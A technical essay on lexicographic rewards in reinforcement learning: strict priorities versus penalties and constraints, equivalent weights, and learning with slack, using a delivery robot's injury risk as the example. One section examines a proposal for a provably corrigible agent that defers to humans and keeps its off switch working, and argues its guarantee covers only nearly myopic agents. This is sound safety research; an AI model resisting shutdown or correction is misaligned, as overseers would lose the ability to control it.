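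If we instead add up the vectors for injuries and deliveries, a delivery keeps its value even if the run ends in an injury. This can change which of two equally risky policies ranks higher. Suppose policy A leads to an injury without a delivery in 10% of runs and a safe delivery in the other 90%. Policy B leads to a delivery followed by an injury in 10% of runs, a safe delivery in 80%, and neither in 10%. Addition without discounting gives both policies the vector (−0.1, 0.9), so they tie. The formula of Shakerinava and colleagues gives B only (−0.1, 0.8), so A ranks higher. Designers who want a strict priority still have to decide whether deliveries before an injury should count.

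If the utility has a finite number of entries, which the axioms alone do not guarantee, the general formula is u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ). Here r(e) is a vector, and Γ(e) is either zero or a lower-triangular matrix with positive numbers on its diagonal.

If temporal γ-indifference with a constant γ replaces memorylessness, the formula simplifies to u(e·τ) = r(e) + γu(τ), and all priorities have the same discount factor. The Safety First formula has a different structure, so designers who want to discount deliveries but not injury risk can assume temporal γ-indifference for safe outcomes only.

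### Best policies under the vector reward

An ordinary finite MDP with a discount factor below 1 has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state and stationary, meaning its action depends only on the current state. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that finite MDPs with lexicographic rewards also have such a policy.

The proof deals with the entries one at a time. In each state, we keep only the actions that are best for the first entry. All policies that use only these actions are equally good on that entry, so we can treat the result as a smaller MDP with the second entry as its scalar reward. We repeat this for each remaining entry.

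The theorem assumes that every diagonal entry of Γ(e) is below 1, just as ordinary theory assumes a discount factor below 1. The Safety First formula violates this assumption because the multiplier on the first entry is 1 for every event that does not end the run. Lowering this multiplier would change the priority. At 0.99 per step, a 2% risk of injury 100 steps from now would count as about 0.73%, so the robot would prefer it to a 1% risk now.

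The conclusion still holds for the Safety First formula if γ(e) is below 1. In a finite MDP, each state has a lowest attainable probability of eventual injury. An action is safest if the robot can still attain this probability after taking it. A robot that always takes safest actions attains the lowest probability, because that probability stays the same on average from one step to the next, so the chance of an injury within any number of steps cannot exceed the lowest attainable probability at the start. Policies that take only safest actions are therefore equally safe, and ordinary discounting is enough to find the best of them for the second entry.

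So giving up continuity does not force the designers to use randomised policies or policies with memory.

### Why constraints are different from priorities

A constrained MDP is another common way to put safety before performance. The agent maximises the expected total of one reward, r₁, but only among policies whose expected total of another reward, r₂, reaches a given threshold. For example, the robot could maximise deliveries while keeping the risk of injury below 0.5%.

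Constraints violate independence as well as continuity. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* shows this with two actions, L and R, taken twice, which produce four histories:

| History | Total r₁ | Total r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The expected total of r₂ must be at least 0, and anything that meets this constraint is better than anything that does not. Let A be a fair coin toss between RL and RR, and let B be LL for certain. A has expected totals of ½ and 0, so it meets the constraint. B has an expected total of −1 for r₂ and fails it, so A is better than B.

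Mixing each of them half and half with RR gives expected totals of ¼ and ½ for the mixture with A, and ½ and 0 for the mixture with B. Both mixtures meet the constraint, so the one with the higher r₁ is better, which is the mixture with B. Mixing in the same lottery has reversed the order, which violates independence.

The paper's example for continuity mistakenly treats RR as violating the constraint, although its r₂ is 1. We can correct this by using LR. Let A be the same coin toss as before, B a fair coin toss between LR and RR, and C a certain LR. A and B both meet the constraint, with expected r₁ of ½ and 0 respectively, while C fails it. So A is better than B, which is better than C. Any mixture of A and C with a positive chance of C has a negative expected r₂, so it is worse than B. With no chance of C, the mixture is just A, which is better than B. No mixture of A and C ties with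 B, so continuity fails.

The violation of independence also affects which policies are best. Suppose the long way carries no risk of injury and a 0.90 chance of delivery, while the shortcut carries a 1% risk and a 0.99 chance. If the risk must not exceed 0.5%, the robot does best by tossing a fair coin to choose between the routes, which gives it a 0.945 chance of delivery. If avoiding injury has strict priority over delivery, the robot always takes the long way.

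The best action in a given state can also depend on where else the robot might have started. Suppose it starts at either the front or the back of the building. A shortcut from either place adds a 1% risk of injury, but raises the chance of delivery by nine percentage points from the front and fifty from the back. If both starts are equally likely, the robot should use its whole risk allowance at the back and never take the shortcut from the front. But if it always starts at the front, it should take that shortcut half the time. Shakerinava and colleagues emphasise that lexicographic rewards differ in this respect, because under them one stationary policy is best from every start.

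### Reducing several rewards to one

Bowling and colleagues require the reward to fit preferences over all conceivable lotteries over histories. Designers who know the environment may only need the reward to rank the policies available there, but Skalse and Abate show that this is usually impossible too.

They consider an MDP with several rewards R₁, …, Rₖ and a rule that ranks its policies by their expected returns J₁, …, Jₖ. They ask whether a single Markov reward in the same MDP, with the same discount factor, gives the same ranking of all policies, including randomised ones. They prove that if any such reward exists, then some weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ also gives that ranking.

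To see why, let d(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s. The policy's expected return under any reward R is the sum of d(s, a)R(s, a) over all states and actions. Suppose R reproduces the ranking. Two policies that match on every one of J₁, …, Jₖ tie in the ranking, so they must also have equal returns under R. Because all these returns are linear in d, the return under R must then be a weighted sum of J₁, …, Jₖ, plus a constant.

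This is similar to the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Skalse and Abate's version does not follow directly from Harsanyi's, because one MDP offers only some of the possible lotteries over trajectories.

A weighted sum cannot represent a strict priority for J₁ over J₂ when randomised policies are allowed. If the weight on J₂ is zero, the sum cannot break ties on J₁. If it is negative, the sum breaks them in the wrong direction. If it is positive, a gain in J₂ outweighs a small enough loss in J₁, and randomised policies make arbitrarily small losses possible.

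This argument does not apply if one of the two rewards alone gives the lexicographic ranking. Skalse and Abate call a reward trivial if all policies have the same return under it, and call two rewards equivalent or opposite if they rank all policies in the same or the reverse order. If R₂ is trivial, equivalent to R₁ or opposite to it, policies that tie on J₁ also tie on J₂, so R₁ alone gives the lexicographic ranking. If R₁ is trivial, R₂ alone gives that ranking.

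The theorem also applies to other ways of combining several rewards:

| Rule for ranking policies | When one Markov reward is enough |
|---|---|
| Strict priority | Only one reward ever matters |
| Highest minimum: rank by the lowest of the expected returns | The same reward has the lowest return under every policy |
| Number of thresholds reached | Every policy reaches the same thresholds |
| Constraint: raise J₁ to a threshold c, then maximise J₂ | J₁ and J₂ rank policies in the same way, no policy exceeds c, or every policy reaches c |

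These failures do not all have the same cause. The preference for the highest minimum has a real-valued utility, the minimum itself, but this is not a weighted sum. No real-valued function represents the strict priority when both rewards matter, because the available pairs (J₁, J₂) then fill a region of the plane and Debreu's argument about disjoint intervals applies.

Skalse and Abate also prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, two Markov rewards rank all trajectories the same way only if one return equals a positive constant times the other, plus a constant. So we can't squash a return as we squashed profits earlier, because no Markov reward has a return equal to the squashed value on every trajectory. It may be possible in a particular environment, for example one where each state can be reached in only one way, so that the state contains the whole history. But designing such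 a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward may not work in another one.

The same problem arises for instructions about what the robot is able to do, such as "always be able to return to the start". For any given environment, designers can list every state from which the robot can return and build a suitable reward from that list. But no single reward works in all environments, because the list changes with the layout. Strict priorities are harder to represent, because usually no reward ranks all policies correctly even in a single known environment.

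### Acceptable policies and multidimensional rewards

Abel and colleagues instead specify a task by listing the acceptable policies. Bowling and colleagues examine two of Abel and colleagues' examples for which no Markov reward exists.

In one example, the only acceptable policy takes one action in the left state and another in the right state, but a robot that follows it never reaches the right state. A second policy differs only in what it would do in the right state. Both policies produce the same histories, so no reward based on what happens can favor one over the other. Bowling and colleagues don't consider this a valid goal, because they judge a policy only by the histories it produces.

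The other example requires an agent to choose different actions in two states. In a simple version, the agent chooses a₁ or a₂, moves to the second state whatever it chose, and chooses again. The acceptable policies are (a₁, a₂) and (a₂, a₁). The return is the sum of a term for the first choice and a term for the second, so

J(a₁, a₂) + J(a₂, a₁) = J(a₁, a₁) + J(a₂, a₂).

The two acceptable policies therefore have the same average return as the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies cannot both have higher returns than both unacceptable ones. This task violates temporal γ-indifference because the first action determines which second action is better. Recording the first action in the state is enough to solve the problem, as adding memory was for the one-parcel robot.

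Another approach is to use several rewards. According to Bowling and colleagues, Miura's *On the expressivity of multidimensional Markov reward* (2022) proves that multidimensional Markov rewards are strictly more expressive than scalar ones. In the task with two choices, for example, one reward could count the agent's choices of a₁ and another its choices of a₂. Accepting a policy only when both totals are positive then gives exactly the two correct deterministic policies.

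Comparing these totals in order of priority cannot represent this task either, however many entries the reward vector has. The equation above holds for each entry, so if neither unacceptable policy scores higher than either acceptable one on the first entry, all four must tie on it. The same argument then applies to the second entry, and to each one after it. What a multidimensional reward can express therefore depends on how its entries are compared as well as on how many it has.

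Bowling and colleagues point out that the additional expressivity requires violating at least one of their axioms. Requiring both totals to be positive violates independence, because the rule rejects the policies (a₁, a₁) and (a₂, a₂) but accepts a fair coin toss between them, which has a positive expected total for both actions. If the designers wanted the agent to choose different actions in every run, this rule would be a mistake.

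### Is reward enough for intelligence?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues propose that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximization of reward". Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in 2022 with *Scalar reward is not enough*. The theorems above are relevant to only part of this exchange. Bowling and colleagues distinguish Sutton's hypothesis from the one in *Reward is enough*.

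Sutton's hypothesis is that every goal has a matching reward. Silver and colleagues' hypothesis is about which abilities help an agent maximise a reward, and it could be true even if some goals have no matching reward. For example, a robot with a penalty of 100 for injuries and a robot that gives strict priority to avoiding them both have to recognise people, predict where they will walk and plan a route. The robots accept different risks but may need much the same intelligence. This also weakens Alexander's argument that real-valued rewards will not lead to AGI.

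The title of Vamplew and colleagues' reply, "Scalar reward is not enough", is correct if "enough" means able to represent every coherent preference, because the robot's strict priority is coherent and scalar rewards cannot represent it. The theorems do not rule out producing an intelligent agent by training with a scalar reward, or prove that such an agent would behave unsafely, since its behavior also depends on its environment and on how well it learns.

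They are more relevant to an argument that Bowling and colleagues derive by combining Sutton's hypothesis with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. They argue that if scalar rewards can express all goals, then solving reinforcement learning is enough to build artificial intelligence. A strict priority is a counterexample to the premise if it counts as a legitimate goal. However, it challenges only the use of scalar rewards, because an agent with a vector reward still maximises reward, and in finite MDPs it still has a best stationary policy.

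A defender of scalar rewards can reply that goals must satisfy continuity, so a strict priority is not a legitimate goal. This would save Sutton's hypothesis from the counterexample, but the defender would then have to justify requiring continuity. If the only reason to require it is that scalar rewards need it, the argument is circular.

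## Choosing a scalar reward that works in one known environment

Designers who know the robot's environment may only need a reward whose best policy there is also best under the strict priority, rather than one that represents the priority everywhere. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a simple scalar reward may suffice in this case. In a finite MDP, a large enough penalty always suffices. The reward of +1 for prescribed actions and −1 for all others would also work, but designers would need to know the best policy before they could specify that reward.

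### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose that an injury ends the run and that the designers discount injuries and deliveries by the same factor. Call a policy's expected discounted number of injuries its risk, and its expected discounted reward for deliveries its value. Because the discount factors are equal, value − M · risk is the expected return of a single reward, which gives the usual amount for deliveries and −M for an injury. (If every run ends within a fixed number of steps, the designers can drop discounting altogether, and the risk is then the plain probability of injury.)

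A finite MDP has infinitely many policies but only finitely many deterministic ones that choose their action by the current state. Let δ be the gap between the lowest risk of any deterministic policy and the next-lowest, and let D be the difference between the highest and the lowest value. Any penalty M above D/δ makes the scalar optimum the lexicographic optimum:

1. A deterministic policy that does not have the lowest risk has at least δ more than the lexicographic optimum. This costs it at least Mδ, which is more than D. Its value can be at most D higher, so its score is lower.
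2. Deterministic policies that share the lowest risk pay the same penalty, so the one with the highest value has the highest score.
3. The risk and value of a randomised policy are weighted averages of those of deterministic policies. Its score therefore cannot exceed the best deterministic score, and it equals that score only if the policy mixes deterministic policies that are all optimal.

If all policies have the same risk, there is no gap δ and any penalty works. The ratio D/δ is the same as the weight for sure outcomes when the higher criterion comes in steps. Although probabilities are continuous, risk comes in steps here because there are finitely many deterministic policies.

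### Two routes

Suppose the robot can take a short route with an injury risk of 0.002 and a value of 10, or a long route with a risk of 0.001 and a value of 4. The strict priority favours the long route. The values differ by 6 and the risks by 0.001, so the injury penalty must exceed 6/0.001 = 6,000 for the scalar reward to favour it too. If the long route's risk is 0.0019 instead, the gap shrinks to 0.0001 and the penalty must exceed 60,000. The table shows the scores.

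| Penalty | Short route | Long route, risk 0.001 | Long route, risk 0.0019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | −1 | −5.5 |
| 7,000 | −4 | −3 | −9.3 |
| 70,000 | −130 | −66 | −129 |

No single penalty works in all environments. Whatever M the designers choose, the robot takes the short route in a building where the two risks differ by less than 6/M.

Rounding the probabilities limits the penalty needed for a single decision, but a sequence of decisions can require a much larger one because the probabilities multiply. If all risks are multiples of 0.0001 and all values lie between 0 and 10, a penalty above 100,000 is enough for any single decision. But suppose a shortcut gains 6 immediately and has a 1-in-10,000 chance of leading into a corridor, where the chance of injury is again 1 in 10,000. The shortcut then adds a 1-in-100-million risk of injury, so the penalty must exceed 600 million to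 outweigh the gain.

### Finding a sufficient penalty

With more than two policies, D/δ can be much larger than necessary. Suppose we add a third route with a risk of 0.01 and a value of 100. The values now range from 4 to 100 and the smallest gap in risk is still 0.001, so D/δ is 96,000. But the third route has only 96 more value and 0.009 more risk than the long route, so any penalty above about 10,667 rules it out, along with the short route. The exact threshold is the highest ratio of extra value to extra risk among all policies riskier than the lexicographic optimum.

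There are usually too many policies to compare one by one. With four actions in each of 100 states, there are about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ deterministic policies. But we only need to make 400 comparisons, one for each action in each state. In each comparison, the robot takes that action once and then follows the lexicographic optimum, which adds risk x and value y compared with following the optimum from the start. The risk x cannot be negative, and if it is zero, y cannot be positive. So if the penalty is above the largest ratio y/x among actions with positive x, no deviation is better than the optimum, whatever state the robot starts in.

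The designers need the lexicographic optimum to calculate these ratios, and once they have it, they don't need a penalty to find it. They can instead find the lowest attainable risk by solving the MDP for risk alone, then solve it again with a guessed penalty M. If the second solution also has the lowest risk, it is lexicographically optimal, because all policies with that risk incur the same penalty, so the solution has the highest value among them. Otherwise, they double M and try again, a process that always ends in a finite MDP.

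### A single environment that defeats every penalty

With a continuous range of actions, there may be no smallest gap. Suppose the robot chooses a speed v between 0 and 1, which has a value of v and an injury risk of v². The strict priority requires v = 0, the only speed without risk. With a penalty of λ, the score is v − λv². Its slope is 1 − 2λv, so for any λ of at least ½ the best speed is

v = 1/(2λ),

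which is never zero. A penalty of 50 gives a speed of 0.01 and a risk of 1 in 10,000. A penalty of 5,000 gives a speed of 0.0001 and a risk of 1 in 100 million.

A finite penalty λ is enough if the risk is proportional to the speed v. With a risk of kv, the score is v(1 − λk), which is negative for every positive speed once λ exceeds 1/k, so the robot stays still.

The ratio of value to risk is 1/k at every speed when the risk is kv, but 1/v when the risk is v². Since 1/v grows without limit as the speed approaches zero, no penalty exceeds it at every speed. If the robot can only choose speeds in steps of 0.01, the highest ratio is 100 and any larger penalty works, but halving the steps doubles the required penalty.

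The failure is mild in this example, because a robot with a high penalty barely moves. More generally, if the set of available actions is closed and bounded and both risk and value vary continuously with the action, the scalar optima get arbitrarily close to lexicographically optimal actions as the penalty grows. Designers who can tolerate a tiny risk may therefore be satisfied with a high penalty, even though it doesn't give exactly the right answer.

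### Penalties, constraints and strict priorities compared

In an appendix, Shakerinava and colleagues compare three ways of handling risk: adding a penalty for it, capping it, and minimising it before anything else. We can apply all three to the two routes:

| Method | Long route, risk 0.001 | Long route, risk 0.0019 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | Long route | Long route |
| Penalty of 7,000 | Long route | Short route |
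| Risk of at most 0.0015 | Each route half the time | No policy qualifies |

The coin toss in the first building has a risk of exactly 0.0015 and a value of 7, while the long route has a value of 4. In the second building, even the safest policy exceeds the cap, so the designers need another rule for what the robot should do.

A cap gives the same result as the strict priority when it equals the lowest attainable risk. In the path-planning example of Shakerinava and colleagues, that cap is zero because a path around the unsafe region exists. In a building where every policy carries some risk, the designers would first have to calculate the lowest attainable risk, and recalculate it whenever the building changes.

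Their penalty produces a path through the unsafe region, but a larger penalty might not. Suppose the region is a disc. We can replace any straight stretch inside it with an arc along the edge, which is at most π/2 times as long. Avoiding the disc therefore adds at most about 0.57 metres for each metre of path inside it. The length saved per unit of risk is therefore limited, so a large enough finite penalty keeps the best path outside.

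### Why the right best policy does not give the right ranking

Suppose the robot can also drive the long route without its parcel. This empty trip has a risk of 0.001 and a value of 0. The strict priority ranks the long route with the parcel first, the empty trip second and the short route third. With a penalty of 7,000, their scores are −3, −7 and −4, so the best policy still ranks first but the other two are in the wrong order. Any penalty above 10,000 ranks all three correctly. At 20,000, for example, the scores are −16, −20 and −30.

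A policy that takes the short route in 10% of runs and the long route in the others has a risk of 0.0011, so the strict priority ranks it below the empty trip. But with a penalty of 20,000 it scores −17.4, above the empty trip's −20. A penalty of 1,000,000 corrects this case but still misranks every policy that takes the short route in less than about 0.4% of runs.

We can see why by plotting each policy's risk on the horizontal axis and its value on the vertical axis. The policies fill a polygon, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. Policies with the same score lie on a straight line with slope M. If M is large enough, the highest-scoring line that touches the polygon meets it only at the lexicographic optimum, so maximizing the score selects the correct policy. But the lines are never vertical, so any line that crosses the interior of the polygon contains policies with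 the same score but different risks. Under the strict priority, such policies are never equally good.

These errors matter when training stops short of the best policy, which is why Skalse and Abate require the whole ranking to be correct.

### Equivalent weights in linear programming

The penalty bound is a special case of an older result about linear programs. Let d(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s. Risk and value are both linear in d, and d must satisfy one linear equation per state, which balances arrivals against departures. Choosing a policy is therefore a linear program, and the corners of its feasible set correspond to deterministic policies.

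The operations researchers Heinz Isermann, Hanif Sherali and Allen Soyster studied lexicographic programs of this kind in the early 1980s. Sherali's *Equivalent weights for lexicographic multi-objective programs* (1982) is about finding weights that are equivalent to a strict priority, meaning that maximising the weighted sum gives the lexicographic optimum. He and Soyster followed it with *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (1983). "Preemptive" is the field's word for a strict priority. According to *Linear lexicographic optimization and preferential bidding system*, most of the literature on linear problems either uses weights or optimises the objectives one after another.

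Equivalent weights are specific to a problem. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* points out that the weights in earlier results depend on the constants on the right-hand side of the constraints. In an MDP, these constants are the probabilities of the starting states, so a weight that works when the robot starts at the front door may fail when it starts at the back. Checking the ratio for every state and action gives a penalty that works from every start. But the transition probabilities are among the coefficients on the left-hand side, so the designers have to check the penalty again if these probabilities change.

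The weights can also become impractically large when there are many priorities. *On lexicographic approximations of integer programs* (2016) describes two constructions from Sherali's work for problems with whole-number variables. The one with smaller weights matches the construction for sure outcomes. With yes/no variables, its weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so the fiftieth is already about 560 trillion. The weights in all known constructions grow at least this fast, which limits these constructions to problems with few variables.

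### Ordered goals for a learning robot

In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Lexicographic Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2021) use such weights to train agents with several goals in order of priority. Each goal is a condition on an infinite run, such as "never enter a dangerous field" or "keep returning to fields 1 and 2". The agent should first maximise the probability of achieving the first goal, then that of the second, and so on.

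The weights depend on p, the smallest nonzero difference between the probabilities with which two deterministic strategies achieve the same goal. The last goal gets a weight of 1, and every other goal gets at least 1 + 1/p times the weight of the next. If p is 0.01, the smallest possible weights for three goals are 10,201, 101 and 1.

To see why this is enough, suppose two strategies first differ on some goal, and one leads by at least p there. That lead times the goal's weight is at least the next goal's weight plus p times the next goal's weight. The leading strategy can lose at most the next goal's weight on that goal, so at least p times that weight remains, which covers the goal after it in the same way. After the last goal, a lead of at least p remains. Any two deterministic strategies that differ on a goal differ by at least p, so these weights rank all of them correctly, not only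 the best one.

An agent cannot observe an infinite run, so Hahn and colleagues use an approximation. Whenever the agent makes progress on some of its goals, it can try to collect their weights as a reward. The run then ends with a small probability, and the agent receives the reward only if it does. This method can overestimate the probability of achieving a goal by up to some error ε, which shrinks as the chance of ending the run shrinks. The weights multiply this error, so the guarantee requires ε times the sum of the weights to be less than p. For the weights 10,201, 101 and 1, ε must be below about one in a million.

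Comparing the estimated probabilities strictly in order would be worse because, as Hahn and colleagues point out, even a tiny error in the first estimate would outweigh all real differences on the other goals. A finite weight at least tolerates errors below a certain size.

Their experiments used much smaller weights. Each goal usually counted 10 times as much as the next, and sometimes 20 times. The proof covers a factor of 20 only if p is at least 1/19, or about 0.053. In one test, a robot moved through a grid of 4 by 7 fields, and half of its moves carried it two fields instead of one when there was room. The order of the goals determined what it learned:

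| First priority | Keeps returning to its target fields | Avoids danger | Reaches a charger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning to the targets | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Avoiding danger | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

When avoiding danger comes first, the weights only have to make the safer strategy's lead of 0.25 on that goal outweigh its deficits of 0.5 on returning and 0.25 on charging. For these two strategies, any factor above about 2.4 between the weights of successive goals is enough, so it is not surprising that 20 worked. The learned strategies matched the theoretical analysis of the grids, and each experiment took less than four minutes.

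### What very large penalties do to learning

Hahn and colleagues tuned their weights and other settings by hand to shorten training, and they did not test how much very large weights slow learning. But we can calculate one effect. Suppose the robot has two routes with the same injury risk of 0.001 and values of 4 and 5, and it compares them by their average scores over many test runs. About one run in a thousand ends in injury and incurs the full penalty, and these rare runs dominate the average.

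With a penalty of 7,000, the robot needs about 98,000 runs on each route before the standard error of the difference between the averages falls to 1, the size of the real difference. With a penalty of 70,000, it needs about 9.8 million. The number of runs grows with the square of the penalty, even though the penalty is irrelevant to the choice because both routes are equally safe.

A larger penalty has the opposite effect when the routes differ in risk. For the original short and long routes, with risks of 0.002 and 0.001, meeting the same standard takes about 147,000 runs at a penalty of 7,000 and about 3,600 at 70,000. The larger penalty widens the gap between the two scores from 1 to 64. A very large penalty therefore makes it easier to learn which route is safer, but harder to learn which of two equally safe routes is more useful. This fits the toy problem of Penlington and colleagues,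 where the lower criterion lost its influence on the search when the gap between the weights grew too quickly.

### Nayebi's safety utilities

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses weight gaps to build a corrigible AI system, one that lets people correct it or shut it down. The system maximises a weighted sum of five utilities. In order of priority, these reward it for deferring to humans, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task.

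In the simplest version, the assistant makes one decision. It can act immediately, wait for a human to approve the action, or switch itself off. The first utility is 1 if it waits and −1 otherwise, and the third is 1 if everything it says is true and −1 otherwise. The second and fourth are 0 at best and fall towards −1 as the assistant changes the off switch or other things it should preserve. The task utility lies between −B and B. If the weights are α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ > 0, the theorem requires

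- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅,
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅, and
- α₄ > (2B/c)α₅,

where c is a positive number no larger than 1 that serves as the smallest step of the fourth utility. The last condition is again a range divided by a step, since the task utility can vary by 2B. With B = 1 and c = 0.1, the weights 34, 30, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy all three conditions. With c = 0.001, the fourth weight would have to be more than 2,000 times the fifth. Without a bound on the task utility or a smallest step, no finite weights would satisfy the conditions.

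Under these assumptions, Nayebi proves that every optimal policy waits for approval, preserves the off switch, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects, and only then pursues the task. Each of the first four utilities is then at its maximum, so the theorem covers situations where the assistant can satisfy all four at once, but it does not establish a strict priority among them. With the weights above, a lie lowers the total by 44 points, while improving the second utility by 0.1 adds only 3. The assistant would therefore not lie to make its off switch work slightly better, even though the off switch ranks higher than honesty.

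Nayebi contrasts this design with a single scalar reward and proves that no such reward can make an agent corrigible across a certain class of environments. But the proposed agent also maximises a single number. The proof also assumes, among other things, that catastrophic states earn a positive reward and that the agent can replace all its later rewards with a higher constant. The result is therefore evidence against rewards that leave out safety, but not against adding safety utilities into one score.

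A second theorem covers several rounds with a discount factor γ, and it needs a much stronger assumption. Three safety margins must each exceed

2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) · γ/(1 − γ).

One of these margins is cα₄ − 2Bα₅, which is less than α₄. The sum in brackets is more than 4α₄, because the first three weights are larger than α₄. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, so γ must be below 1/9. If c is 0.1, γ must be below 1/81.

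With a discount factor of 1/9, a reward two rounds away counts for only about 1% of its value, so the guarantee covers only agents that hardly look ahead. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1, but this cannot satisfy the condition, because the limit of 1/9 holds for any choice of weights. An agent that looks further ahead might still behave as intended, but proving that would require a different argument.

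## Planning and learning with rewards kept in order of priority

If no penalty is large enough, or the designers cannot find one that is, they can keep injuries and deliveries as separate rewards. The robot can then plan for one reward at a time, as in the proof that finite MDPs with lexicographic rewards have a best stationary policy.

### The Bellman step for two rewards

Let R₁ and R₂ be the two rewards and P(s′ | s, a) the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. If the robot takes action a in state s and then does as well as possible on the first reward, its expected return is

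Q₁(s, a) = R₁(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V₁(s′),

where V₁(s′) is the highest value of Q₁ in s′. This is a Bellman equation, and value iteration solves it by starting with V₁ = 0 everywhere and recalculating until the values settle. The robot then keeps the set A₁(s) of all actions for which Q₁(s, a) = V₁(s). For the second reward, it solves

Q₂(s, a) = R₂(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V₂(s′),

where V₂(s′) is the highest value of Q₂ among the actions in A₁(s′) only.

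This restriction has to apply to later states as well as the current one. Suppose the robot can enter a building through the lobby or the courtyard. In the lobby, it can drive through a crowd, with a 1% risk of injury and a 99% chance of delivery, or around it, with no risk and a 90% chance. The courtyard has a single route, with no risk and a 95% chance of delivery. Both entrances offer a route without risk, so they tie on the first reward. If the robot calculated its best chance of delivery without the restriction, it would choose the lobby for the 99% chance, but then drive around the crowd and have only a 90% chance. With the restriction, it calculates a 90% chance for the lobby and correctly chooses the courtyard.

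### Why learned values break ties

The procedure follows the strict order of priority if the robot knows all the probabilities and calculates exactly. A robot that learns from experience has to estimate Q₁. In Q-learning, a standard method, after each action the robot moves its estimate for that action a little towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

Suppose two routes both have a true injury risk of 0.0100, but one leads to a delivery in 99% of runs and the other in 50%. If the robot estimates the risks at 0.0101 and 0.0099, it takes the second route, which lowers its chance of delivery from 99% to 50% without making injury any less likely. More training shrinks the errors, but the two estimates will almost never be exactly equal, so estimation error will still determine which route the robot takes.

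The usual remedy is to add slack, so that the robot keeps every action whose estimated value is within some τ of the best. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that Q-learning with slack converges to a lexicographically optimal policy in a finite MDP, provided that the robot keeps trying every action and τ is positive but smaller than the difference between the true values of any two actions in the same state.

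As printed, this condition excludes exact ties, since tied actions have a difference of zero, and that would leave only cases where the second reward never matters. But the argument seems to need only the nonzero differences. If the true risks are 0.0100, 0.0100 and 0.0104, any slack τ below 0.0004 eventually works, because the estimates for the tied actions end up within τ of each other and the third stays further away. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually don't know the smallest gap in advance.

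### How slack adds up over a run

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, use slack for a different reason. They object that a strict order can be too rigid, because it rules out accepting a minimal risk for a large reduction in cost. Their lexicographic value iteration therefore lets designers say how much of a higher-priority reward they would give up. Wray and Zilberstein (2015), in *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, extend the approach to agents that cannot observe their exact state.

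The robot can use its slack again at every step. If each action is at most τ worse than the best one, the total loss on the first reward is at most

τ + γτ + γ²τ + … = τ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, a slack of 0.0005 can therefore raise the discounted risk of a whole run by up to 0.05, a hundred times as much. To keep the total loss within a limit δ, the slack per step must be at most (1 − γ)δ. For a limit of 0.0005, that is 0.000005, which may well be smaller than the errors in the estimates.

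*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) reports that Wray and colleagues proved their algorithm converges to the desired policy for suitable slacks, but that such slacks are generally too tight to express what users want. Later researchers found that the algorithm can still be useful when designers ignore these limits on slack, although convergence is then no longer guaranteed.

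Skalse and colleagues prove that the loss on the first reward is at most τ/(1 − γ) for their learning algorithm, for any τ. In the limit, the loss on the second reward has the same bound, because slack on the first reward only adds actions to choose from. They give no bound for a third reward. Slack on the second reward can allow an action that is far worse on the third, as happened with the third cost in robot motion planning.

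### Cycles and choices that depend on the menu

Slack also changes what the robot prefers. Suppose it allows a slack of 0.0005 and has three routes:

| Route | Risk of injury | Chance of delivery |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0100 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.0104 | 0.93 |
| C | 0.0108 | 0.96 |

Comparing the routes in pairs produces a cycle, as with the fixed tolerance in robot motion planning. B beats A and C beats B on deliveries, but A beats C on risk. The psychologist Amos Tversky studied preferences of this kind in 1969 and called them lexicographic semiorders.

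A robot that keeps a current favourite and compares each new route with it can end up with any of the three, depending on the order in which it meets them. If it meets them in the order A, B, C, it ends up with C, the riskiest. If the order is C, A, B, it ends up with B, and if the order is B, C, A, it ends up with A.

The algorithms of Wray and of Skalse avoid the cycle by measuring slack from the best available action. With all three routes open, the lowest risk is 0.0100, so A and B qualify and the robot takes B. If A closes, the lowest risk becomes 0.0104, so C qualifies and the robot takes it instead of B. Closing a route the robot would not have used makes it accept a higher risk. No ranking of the routes can produce both choices, so neither a number nor a vector can represent them.

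A fixed threshold avoids this. Tercan and Prabhu illustrate the difference with a journey, where slack means taking at most 20% longer than the fastest possible time and a threshold means arriving within 30 minutes. If the robot treats all risks up to 0.0105 as equally good, it takes B whether or not A is open. Its preferences are transitive because it compares the clipped risks in strict order. But this rule is the same as a constraint, so it violates independence, and the designers have to know what level of risk is attainable. If every route in a building has a risk below the threshold, the robot ignores risk.

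### The failure of thresholded Q-learning

*Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (1998), by Zoltán Gábor, Zsolt Kalmár and Csaba Szepesvári, introduced the first learning algorithm of this kind. Tercan and Prabhu describe the algorithm as clipping each learned value at a threshold, so that the agent turns to the next reward once the value reaches that threshold. Skalse and colleagues instead equate it with their own algorithm with the slack set to zero. The two descriptions agree if no value can reach its threshold.

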